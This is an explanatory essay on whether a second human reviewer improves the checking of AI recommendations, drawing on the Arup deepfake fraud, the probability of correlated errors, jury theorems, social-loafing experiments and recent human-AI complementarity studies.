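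The engineering firm Arup lost about HK$200 million (US$26 million) to a fraud of this kind in January 2024. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), he at first suspected phishing, but dropped his doubts after joining a video conference where the people looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised.

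The colleagues were deepfakes, realistic imitations made with AI. The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, describes the case without naming Arup. Police believe that the criminals made the video from public online clips and recordings of the impersonated officer. The criminals had recorded the whole meeting in advance, so the employee never interacted with anyone in it. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

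The South China Morning Post reported that the instructions covered 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. By then the employee had an email, a video of the chief financial officer, the apparent presence of other staff and a series of messages. Because the same criminals had produced all of these, together they were little stronger evidence than the first email, which he had been right to suspect. They would have been strong evidence if they had come from different people.

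Arup said that the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems, according to Dezeen. They didn't need to, because for a week everything the employee knew about the transaction came from them. A second signatory who watched the same recording would probably have approved the transfers too, so a two-person rule would have helped only if the second person had checked a different source.

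The fraud came to light when the employee raised the matter with headquarters, which was in effect a late call-back. The Hong Kong police advise people to verify by telephone any request for money made in a video or audio recording. They also suggest asking the person on a call to turn their head or answer test questions. Those tests would have exposed a recording like the one in the Arup case, but they may stop working as deepfakes get better at responding live. A call to a known number does not depend on spotting flaws in the image.

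A call-back, like the authentication of a launch order, shows only that an instruction is genuine. The person who answers may still be mistaken. If someone at Revlon had phoned Citibank that evening to ask whether the principal was staying in the bank, the Citibank team would have said yes, because they believed it was.

Asking an AI whether it is sure of its advice is the closest equivalent of replying to the suspicious email. A water engineer who doubts a recommended chlorine dose may get a clear, confident and even correct explanation, but it comes from the system that recommended the dose and will probably repeat the false sensor reading. The equivalent of a call-back would be phoning the treatment works and asking an operator to test the water by hand.

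## How much a second reviewer adds: the arithmetic of independence

Three people approved the Revlon payment, but the second and third added no protection because they shared the maker's mistake. A second reviewer adds much more protection if their mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. We can use simple probability to calculate how much more, including when the mistakes are only partly independent.

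The water utility's AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Suppose that an engineer working alone approves a wrong recommendation with probability p = 0.2. This figure is invented and fairly optimistic, since even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment did much worse when the AI was wrong.

If one engineer reviews 20 wrong recommendations and approves each with probability 0.2, then 20 × 0.2 = 4 get through on average. If a second engineer with the same error rate must also approve, fewer get through. When the two are independent, meaning that one's mistake on a case does not make the other's more likely, both approve the same wrong recommendation with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 get through on average. A third independent engineer would cut the average to 0.16, removing another 0.64, compared with the 3.2 removed by the second.

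### When mistakes go together

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.2 is valid only if the engineers make errors independently. In general, the chance that both approve a wrong recommendation is the chance that the first approves it times the chance that the second approves it *given that the first did*. If both engineers trained under the same chemist, that second probability may be well above 0.2.

A correlation coefficient, ρ (rho), measures how far the mistakes go together. Let A equal 1 if the first engineer wrongly approves a recommendation and 0 if not, and let B do the same for the second. Each has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance of A and B is the probability that both err, minus p², and the correlation is that covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives:

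P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. At ρ = 0, the independent case, it gives 0.04, so on average 0.8 of 20 wrong recommendations get through. At ρ = 0.5 it gives 0.12, and 2.4 get through. At ρ = 1 the engineers always err together, so 4 get through and the second signature catches no additional honest mistakes.

Correlation raises a pair's error rate by a larger factor when the reviewers are better. If p is 0.2, a correlation of 0.1 raises the pair's error rate from 4% to 5.6%. If the utility hires better engineers and p falls to 0.01, the same correlation raises the rate from 0.01% to about 0.11%. The better pair is still far safer, but an estimate that assumed independence would be too low by a factor of about eleven.

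### How safety engineers allow for shared failures

Designers of industrial plants faced this problem with machinery. Two backup pumps protect a plant if one of them wears out, but not if a flood reaches both. Engineers call the flood a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once, and a popular way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β (beta) of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable all the units, while the rest occur independently. For two units the chance of a joint failure is roughly:

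βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If a tenth of the engineers' mistakes have a common cause, this gives 0.02 + 0.0324 = 0.0524, and about 1.05 wrong recommendations get through. If half do, it gives 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, and 2.2 get through. (The formula suits rare failures and runs very slightly low at a p as large as 0.2.)

The beta-factor model is useful for deciding where to spend effort. Suppose that β is 0.5 and the utility runs a training course that halves each engineer's careless mistakes. A lone engineer's wrong approvals fall from 4 to 3, but the pair's fall only from 2.2 to 2.05, because the second engineer was already catching most of those mistakes. Halving the shared causes instead, perhaps by adding a second chlorine sensor, would reduce the pair's wrong approvals to 1.2.

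Engineers can estimate β for pumps from records of past failures, but a utility that has just started taking AI advice has no such records for its engineers.

Specialists in human error can estimate the effect of dependence with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) developed for the US nuclear regulator in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst first estimates how likely a person is to fail at a task alone. If the task follows another that has already failed, the analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, based on factors such as how closely the two tasks are related and how soon one follows the other. Each level has an equation that gives the adjusted failure probability. The five results below start from p = 0.2 and treat the second engineer's review as the later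 task.

| Level of dependence | Equation | Chance the second engineer errs, given that the first did | Wrong recommendations approved by both, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.31 | 1.26 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 4 |

The "high" row matches the result for ρ = 0.5 because both give certain failure a weight of 50%. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five equations are weighted averages of the ordinary error rate and certain failure, with weights on certain failure of 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100%. When two reviewers have the same error rate, that weight is the correlation ρ.

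According to Yang and Park, the handbook's weights have no documented technical basis, and analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the weights from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and one person performed both actions in each pair, so the results are weak evidence of how two people check each other. They still suggest that the "low" and "moderate" levels may assume too little dependence. In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a newer method for analyzing how a first failure changes the circumstances in which people perform later actions.

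THERP leaves the analyst to judge what makes a check independent, and industry often applies the term loosely. In *Check Mate*, a paper on human checks in high-hazard industries, Watson and Sides (2018) say that an independent check needs separation in time and distance and different sources of information. At a nuclear operator they helped review, checks had become habitual and some staff relied on someone else to spot errors. They also note that one person sometimes does better than two.

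A second veto can let more bad advice through only if something else changes, such as how carefully each reviewer works. People may make less effort when someone else shares the responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. If two independent engineers each relax until they miss 45% of wrong recommendations instead of 20%, the pair lets through an average of 4.05 out of 20 (20 × 0.45 × 0.45), slightly more than the 4 that one careful engineer would miss. If their mistakes also have a correlation of 0.25, the pair loses its advantage over one careful engineer once each misses about 38%.

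### Reviewers who never speak can still fail together

A partial remedy is to keep the engineers apart. If they sit in different buildings and never discuss a recommendation, neither can influence the other. This removes one source of correlation but leaves another.

Suppose that 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations are blatant, and every engineer catches them. The other 10 are subtle, and any engineer misses each of them with probability 0.4. The average miss rate is still 0.2, so a lone engineer still lets through 4 on average. If two engineers never speak, the probability that both miss a given subtle error is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so 1.6 get through on average, twice the 0.8 from the simple calculation.

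For any one recommendation, the engineers in this example are independent. Their misses are correlated across all 20 when we don't know which are subtle. If the first engineer has missed an error, it must be one of the subtle ones, so the second engineer's chance of missing it is 0.4 rather than 0.2.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved the general result in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, a NASA report. Aircraft designers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program to the same specification and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee gave each input a difficulty, θ (theta), the proportion of programmers whose version would get it wrong. If the utility treats engineers like versions and recommendations like inputs, the chance that two of them fail together is the average of θ², which works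 out as:

P(both err) = p² + Var(θ)

Var(θ), the variance of the difficulty, measures how much difficulty varies from case to case. In the example it is 0.04, which doubles the error rate from 0.04 to 0.08 and amounts to a correlation of 0.25. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every wrong recommendation is equally hard to spot. Reviewers chosen separately from the same pool will fail independently only under that condition, which is hard to believe of water treatment or any other field.

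Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions, deciding by majority vote, would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. They used an invented but plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, in which every version handled almost 99% of inputs correctly. The answer was 5 versions assuming independence, but 17 after allowing for the spread of difficulty.

An experiment soon supported the theory. John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Even so, groups of three versions that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups were considerably worse than some single versions, so even if a second reviewer helps on average,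 an organisation may be unlucky with the particular pair it has.

The tenfold improvement suggests that the voting approach is worth keeping, although critics often cited the failure of independence in that experiment as a reason to drop it. It also suggests that the mistake was multiplying the programs' failure rates to estimate the system's. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs do not make a system that fails once in a million, so someone has to measure how often the pair fails.

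### Errors that nobody can see

Some wrong recommendations, such as the one caused by the drifted chlorine sensor, may be impossible to detect from the material in front of the reviewers. Suppose that 4 of the 20 are of this kind and the other 16 are easy to catch. One engineer would let 4 through, and so would two or ten engineers.

The table compares this case with the earlier ones. In every row, one engineer has exactly the same error rate.

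| How the 20 wrong recommendations differ | One engineer | Two engineers | Three engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard to spot | 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 10 always caught, 10 missed 40% of the time | 4 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 always caught, 4 invisible | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A manager who knows only that engineers miss one wrong recommendation in five can't tell which row the utility is in, because the rows differ in why the engineers miss them. Eckhardt and Lee's model also covers the mixed case. If 4 errors are invisible to every engineer and each engineer independently misses a fifth of the other 16, one engineer lets through 7.2 errors on average, two let through 4.64 and three let through 4.13. Extra reviewers quickly catch most of the remaining visible errors but none of the invisible ones.

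The utility could test how independent its engineers' judgments are by planting recommendations that it knows to be wrong and having two engineers judge each one separately. Out of 100 planted errors, independent engineers would both miss about 4, and engineers whose misses have a correlation of 0.25 would both miss about 8. Chance could easily move either number by two or three, so a small trial would not settle much. The trial would also include only errors that somebody at the utility thought of, so it would measure the gap between the first two rows of the table reasonably well but could miss the effect in the third row altogether.

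### Choosing reviewers who find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version came from the same pool of programmers using the same methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what would happen if the teams had to use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulties, θ₁ and θ₂, and its own average error rate, p₁ and p₂:

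P(both err) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and both methods then fail on the same case less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose one engineer at the utility judges recommendations by following the chemistry, and another by comparing them with what the plant did in similar weather. The first misses 30% of the errors in half of the cases and 10% in the other half. The second misses 10% in the first half and 30% in the other, so each misses 20% overall. Two engineers who both follow the chemistry would let through 1.0 of the 20 wrong recommendations, two independent reviewers 0.8, and one engineer of each kind 0.6.

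Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify relying on negative covariance in a real system. They mention two data sets, and the only negative correlation came from a rather contrived experiment. There is better support for the more modest conclusion that pairing two methods that are equally good on average should work better than using one of them twice, even if they still share many difficulties.

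The proviso about equal quality matters. In the earlier case with 10 blatant errors and 10 subtle ones, two ordinary engineers let through 1.6. If someone from another department replaces one of them, using an entirely different approach but missing half of all errors, blatant or subtle, the pair lets through 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2. The newcomer's mistakes are independent of the engineer's, but the pair does worse because the newcomer makes too many.

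Keeping reviewers apart can also have drawbacks that this arithmetic leaves out. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family. Boeing decided against it for the 777, reasoning that it would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Likewise, if a utility forbids its two engineers to talk, one may never hear from the other that the sensor has been behaving strangely.

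### Juries, and what a group can learn from the same evidence

A utility might ask whether twenty reviewers would be better than two. The classic argument for large groups is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that if the members' judgements are independent and each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

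If engineers each catch 80% of wrong recommendations and err independently, a committee of three deciding by majority lets through 2.08 out of 20 on average, a committee of five 1.16, and a committee of eleven 0.23. If these assumptions held in practice, an organisation could make such errors as rare as it liked by enlarging the committee.

Independence is the weak assumption, even when voters decide in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists common causes that push separate voters in the same direction, including shared evidence, shared training and concepts, and surroundings such as a hot or noisy room. If one voter gets a question wrong, it is more likely that something misled everybody.

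The voters are independent once these common causes are taken as fixed, just as the two engineers were independent for any single recommendation. But fixing the causes undermines the theorem's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The utility's engineers are probably right about most of the recommendations it receives, but they are probably wrong about most of those that arrive with a false sensor reading, and on those the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong. If each engineer approves a certain kind of bad advice 60% of the time, a majority of three approves it 65% of the time.

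*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) adapts the Condorcet jury theorem to jurors who share the same evidence, as most juries do. The model assumes that jurors learn about the facts only through that evidence and that, given the evidence, they judge independently. It also assumes that, for every body of evidence, each juror is more likely than not to reach the "ideal interpretation", the conclusion that the best possible reader would draw without knowing the truth. Under these assumptions, as the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

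So a large panel of engineers becomes very good at reading the screen. If the screen would mislead even an ideal reader about 4 of the 20 wrong recommendations, a growing panel will settle at catching 16 and approving 4. More skilful engineers can reach that result with a smaller panel but can't improve on it, because skilful readers of a misleading screen reach the wrong conclusion more reliably than poor ones.

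In Condorcet's model, enough unanimous jurors can make a conclusion practically certain, but in Dietrich and List's model, unanimity can't raise confidence above the level that the evidence supports. They remark that even a unanimous guilty vote by ten million jurors might not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose that an ideal reader would find all 980 of the utility's good recommendations sound, and also the 4 misleading ones. Then about one approved recommendation in 246 will be wrong, however many engineers sign.

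This limit applies only to reviewers who have the same evidence and nothing else. An engineer who remembers that the sensor drifted last spring may refuse to sign because of something that is not on the screen. The model also depends on jurors usually reading the evidence well, which is doubtful if the evidence includes a persuasive explanation from an AI. If most engineers misread a particular kind of evidence, a bigger panel will misread it more consistently.

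### The good advice that two reviewers block

Requiring two approvals also blocks more good recommendations, because either person can refuse. If each engineer independently rejects 5% of good recommendations, the probability that both approve a good one is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the pair blocks 9.75% of them. Of the utility's 980 good recommendations, one engineer would block 49 and two would block about 96.

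Adding the second engineer therefore stops 3.2 more wrong recommendations and about 47 more good ones, or nearly 15 good for each wrong. The second engineer is well worth adding if the wrong recommendations could poison people and the good ones would only have saved a little chlorine, but may not be if the good ones include urgent responses to contamination.

With correlated mistakes, the second engineer blocks fewer additional good recommendations as well as catching fewer additional bad ones. If the engineers' wrong rejections have a correlation of 0.5, the pair blocks about 72 good recommendations instead of 96. When both kinds of mistake are equally correlated, the ratio of nearly 15 to one does not change.

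The two kinds of mistake need not be equally correlated, though. Two engineers may miss the same wrong recommendations because they rely on the same sensor, yet reject good ones for unrelated reasons, one because he distrusts changes at weekends and the other because she dislikes large doses. In the worst case the utility still lets through 4 wrong recommendations and blocks 96 good ones, so the second reviewer adds rejections of good recommendations but no protection against honest error.

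Random refusals stop some invisible errors, because each engineer also refuses 5% of the wrong recommendations that look exactly like good ones. Two independent engineers would stop about 0.4 of the 4 invisible errors this way. Adding more people with a veto would stop more of them, but it would block good advice at the same rate, and with enough people almost nothing would be approved.

Having a third engineer decide only when the first two disagree gives the same result as a majority vote of three, but the third engineer would have to review only about 100 of the 1,000 recommendations. If all three are independent, 2.08 wrong recommendations get through and the utility blocks only about 7 good ones, both fewer than with a single engineer. A rule requiring both signatures protects better against wrong recommendations, letting through only 0.8.

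The benefit of a tie-breaker also depends heavily on the engineers' errors being independent. Suppose there are 10 blatant errors and 10 subtle ones, and each engineer misses the subtle ones 40% of the time. A majority of three then lets through about 3.5 wrong recommendations, hardly better than one engineer's 4, while requiring both engineers to approve lets through only 1.6. A utility that worries mostly about subtle errors would do better to let either engineer stop a change and accept that it will sometimes refuse good advice.

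## Whether two people check a machine better than one

Calculating a second reviewer's benefit from independent error rates assumes that both reviewers work as carefully as they would alone. Psychologists have tested whether pairs do so when they check an automated system. Most early experiments found little or no gain from the second person, but some later ones found a large gain. The differences between these experiments suggest when a second reviewer is worth having.

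### Pairs on a simulated flight deck

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes two experiments from the late 1990s with a simple flight program. In the first, 80 students used a joystick to track a moving target while pressing buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, and students without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although the experimenter had told them that the gauges and map were always accurate and the aid was not.

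Students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

The second experiment tested whether a partner would help. Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot had to help watch for events while doing two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The aid again gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events.

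Across the whole experiment, participants on average missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, an error rate of about 54% on the instructions. Pairs and solo participants did not differ significantly on either measure. If two people made errors independently at that 54% rate and both had to agree before acting, they would follow about 1.8 of the six wrong instructions.

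However, the co-pilots had less power than a second reviewer has under a two-person rule. The pilot could press a button without the co-pilot's agreement, so a co-pilot who noticed a wrong instruction had to look up from the sums and speak in time. The experiment is good evidence that a busy second observer adds little, but weaker evidence about a second person whose approval the system requires.

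Skitka also varied the training. Some participants learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. On average, the first group followed 3.84 wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference, and nothing reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published these results in an aviation psychology journal.

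The training about bias may have made people better at spotting bad instructions, or it may only have made them more reluctant to follow any instruction. *Beyond AI advice* distinguishes these two effects and points out that general reluctance makes people less accurate when the machine is usually right. Skitka analysed only the errors on the trick events, so we cannot tell from that analysis which effect the training had.

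NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel study with professional pilots in a more realistic simulator. According to Skitka, these crews also showed automation bias. But all the pilots flew in pairs, so the study could not show how much worse they would have done alone.

### Why people check less when they share the job

Skitka suspected that pairs might suffer from social loafing. Psychologists first measured it in physical tasks, where people pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly with others than alone. It also affects attention. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which three-person groups watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

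A common explanation, from the psychologists Karau and Williams, is that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to affect the result. Checking a machine is especially vulnerable to this loss of effort, because one diligent person could usually do the whole job and the second person's work seems to add nothing.

The flight experiment could not confirm this, because Skitka counted errors and did not record how often each person looked at the gauges. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured the checking itself. In the study, 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to supervise a system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and proposed an action. Participants could verify each of the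 144 diagnoses by clicking on two raw readings.

In half of the conditions, participants worked alone. The other participants believed that a person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that the experimenters would evaluate only the team's result. The computers were not actually connected, and the experimenters combined the two partners' records afterwards.

People working alone fully checked 112.28 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while those who thought they had a partner checked 84.56, a quarter fewer. Counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked, the pairs covered 125.00, but this was not statistically significantly more than people working alone.

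The second person may still have helped, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a real advantage of 13 checks. If two people had each checked independently and as often as the solo participants did, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses, a gain of 25. The pairs therefore seem to have lost about half of that gain to social loafing. The loss might have grown in a longer session, because solo participants checked slightly more as time went on and those with partners checked slightly less. Most of the pairs' lead came in the first eight minutes or so.

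The system in this experiment never made a mistake, which is realistic for a reliable machine, so Cymek and colleagues measured effort rather than errors caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments of the same type that did measure errors caught. People who shared the monitoring and expected the experimenters to judge only the team found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

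Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out when loafing would cancel the benefit of extra checkers. Each member of a team of *n* chooses how carefully to watch, which fixes a probability π (pi) of missing an error. Watching more carefully costs effort, and if an error gets past everyone, everyone suffers the same penalty B. If an error occurs with probability π₀, one member's extra care matters only when all the others have missed it, so its value is proportional to:

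π₀ × πⁿ⁻¹ × B

Since π is less than one, this value shrinks as *n* grows, and each member takes less care. The chance that an error gets past the whole team, π₀πⁿ, may rise or fall, depending on how quickly extra care becomes harder.

Suppose that halving one's miss rate always takes the same amount of effort. Then the two effects cancel exactly, and two engineers at the water utility would let through as many wrong recommendations as one. If each further halving takes more effort than the last, which seems likely for people who are already careful, the pair does better than one engineer but not as well as two engineers working independently at full effort. Cheng's model assumes that checkers are purely calculating and have no professional pride, so it is better at showing how loafing could cancel the gain than at predicting whether it will.

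People may also relax when a machine has checked first. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked first. The robot's marks were correct until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five, and those working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and took their time, so the students working after the robot apparently paid less attention to what they looked at. An engineer who reviews AI advice could have two reasons to relax, because the AI has already examined the data and a colleague will examine it next.

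### Two pilots over northern Iraq

Relying on a colleague can be deadly even when neither person is lazy. In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq when they met two helicopters. The lead pilot flew past them and identified them as Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq operated. His wingman also made a pass and radioed "tally two", meaning he could see two aircraft. The leader took this as confirmation. The wingman later said he had not identified the helicopters himself and had trusted the leader. Each pilot then shot one down. They were US Army Black Hawks, and all 26 people aboard died.

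The two pilots should have been a good check on each other. Both had training and a view of the target, and the wingman was the senior officer, so he had the standing to object. But the leader was unsure of his sighting and thought his wingman had confirmed it, while the wingman had made no identification of his own and believed the leader had.

The radio call could have meant either "I see them" or "I agree that they are hostile". A signature on an approval form is just as ambiguous. If the water utility's second engineer signs after reading only the recommendation, the first may take the signature to mean that someone has checked the sensor data. If each engineer had to write down what they checked and what they found, the form would at least show that nobody had looked at the data.

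### Whether more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra people can make a dangerous system less safe, and warned that adding guards could backfire in three ways.

One is common-mode failure, also called common-cause failure. Adding a person can add a new way for the whole system to fail. Each new guard, for example, is also a possible traitor with a weapon and a pass. The utility would face this risk if the rule let more people change the chemical dose. If the rule only let more people refuse changes, a disloyal second engineer could block good ones but could not poison anyone alone.

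Sagan's second problem, shirking, is the same thing as social loafing. His third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel better protected. A utility that trusts its two-signature rule might let the AI recommend larger changes, or might run fewer laboratory tests. The water could then become less safe even if the second engineer did an excellent job. Experiments that give solo workers and pairs the same task cannot detect this, because the experimenter has fixed the level of risk.

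Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple calculation in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero.

The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn replied in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He accepted that guards affect one another's work, and added that hurried expansion might make matters worse, for example by tiring staff with longer hours. But he argued that Sagan had shown only that the problem needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring little benefit. Sagan's result also depended on an assumed rate of shirking for which no public data existed. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, total effectiveness climbs well above Sagan's peak and never collapses.

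The table below shows the results under both assumptions, and under a milder one that Bunn also considered, assuming the guards succeed if at least one of them does.

| Effect of each added guard on everyone's effectiveness | 1 guard | 2 guards | 3 guards | 5 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 94% | 98% | over 99% |
| Multiplied by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| Multiplied by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
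| Reduced by 15 percentage points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 56% |

Whether to add a fifth guard depends heavily on the assumptions, but a second guard helps under all of them, even Sagan's pessimistic ones. His argument is therefore weaker against a two-person rule than against adding a fourth or fifth approver. The rule would still fail if people relaxed much more than he assumed, as the participants in the 2018 experiments apparently did.

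Bunn also pointed out that a larger guard force may work better in ways that Sagan left out. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, and might stay if there were more of them. A very small force may also lack the people to apply a two-person rule to its most critical jobs. Bunn proposed settling the matter with data from mock attacks designed by teams independent of the guards, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three problems, though the results of a simulation, like the table above, depend on what its designer assumes about people.

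### What the reviews found, and an experiment that disagrees

Two-person checks are common, but the published evidence on them is thin. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched for studies in high-risk industries other than healthcare and found nine, most of fair quality. Two were on aviation, three on chemical manufacturing, and four on proofreading or visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one.

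Hospitals have more experience with two-person checks, because many require nurses to double-check high-risk drugs. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often staff did the check. Across the studies, staff carried out the required check for between 52% and 97% of doses. No study examined whether double checking reduced harm to patients. When staff skip half the checks, a hospital's results are weak evidence of how well the checks work, but good evidence of how staff follow a two-person rule on a busy ward.

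Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, has since found a clear advantage for pairs. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise, with the letter F as a harmless lookalike. A tenth of the pictures contained an E. In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. For every nine targets, solo inspectors found 3.58 and pairs found 6.38. Pairs also raised more false alarms over the whole session, 3.00 compared with 1.60 for solo inspectors. In the second experiment, where the second inspector saw marks supposedly made by the first, pairs again found more targets than solo inspectors.

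The inspectors in the first experiment did not loaf. Each one spent about as long on a picture as someone working alone, so the pairs spent about twice as long in total. Two features of the task probably helped. The inspectors had nothing else to do, whereas Skitka's co-pilots had sums to do and the chemical plant operators had two other jobs. The search was also hard enough that a solo inspector missed more than half the targets, which gave each partner good reason to think their effort mattered.

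The evidence from real mammograms in hospitals is less clear. Cymek notes that in some studies, two radiologists reading the same images detected slightly more cancers than one. In others, there was no difference, or false alarms outweighed the gain.

Reviewing AI advice differs from all these tasks. The participants were mostly students who worked for about an hour, and nobody came to harm if they were wrong. Engineers answerable for a town's water would presumably try harder, but an hour in a laboratory can't show how two years of good advice would affect their vigilance. The partner was often imaginary, and those experiments could not measure what two colleagues gain by discussing a doubt. In the flight and chemical plant tasks, anyone who looked at the gauges or raw readings would know at once whether the machine was right, whereas the readings from a drifted chlorine sensor would support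 the AI's mistaken advice.

### Newer studies with AI models

Research from 2025 and 2026 on people checking modern AI has mostly tested one person at a time. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 test items from eight datasets to see how well people and AI models judge AI output, separately and together. With the kinds of AI assistance they tried, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. On average, combining human and AI judgements was little better than using whichever was better alone.

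*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in 122 questions that an AI model had answered with low confidence, 76 of them wrongly. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped them considerably on the questions it had got right, but gave no significant benefit on the ones it had got wrong, where an organisation most needs a human reviewer. The findings suggest that each member of a pair would have a high error rate on these questions. A second reviewer could therefore catch many of the first's errors, but only if the two make mistakes on different questions.

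*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) offers some evidence on whether people's errors are independent. The study had people diagnose cancer individually, then combined their answers into simulated committees. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and committees 70.5%. Committees would have reached 75.6% if their members' errors had been independent, so the actual gain was only about a third of what independence predicts. The members never met, so neither loafing nor deference can explain the shortfall. Some cases were probably harder for everybody.

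### Making each reviewer answerable

The best-supported remedy for loafing is to tell reviewers that someone will look at their individual work. In the 2018 experiments, a third group shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance. They checked the automation about as often as people working alone and found about as many failures, and as pairs they did better than one person. The task was the same and they still had a partner, so the loafing seems to have come from low motivation.

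Telling people they are accountable may not be enough to produce this effect. In an earlier simulator study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make some pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. Feeling responsible may improve checking, or careful pilots may tend to feel responsible. *Redundant systems influences on performance* adds that a person's position in a chain of checks can strengthen or obscure accountability, which fits the common complaint that each signer relies on the other.

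At the water utility, the software could record each engineer's decision separately, along with the time they spent and the data they opened, and a supervisor could discuss the record with each of them. Time and clicks alone are poor measures, since the students who worked after the robot searched as much of each board as the others but still missed more. The utility would do better to score engineers on whether they catch errors.

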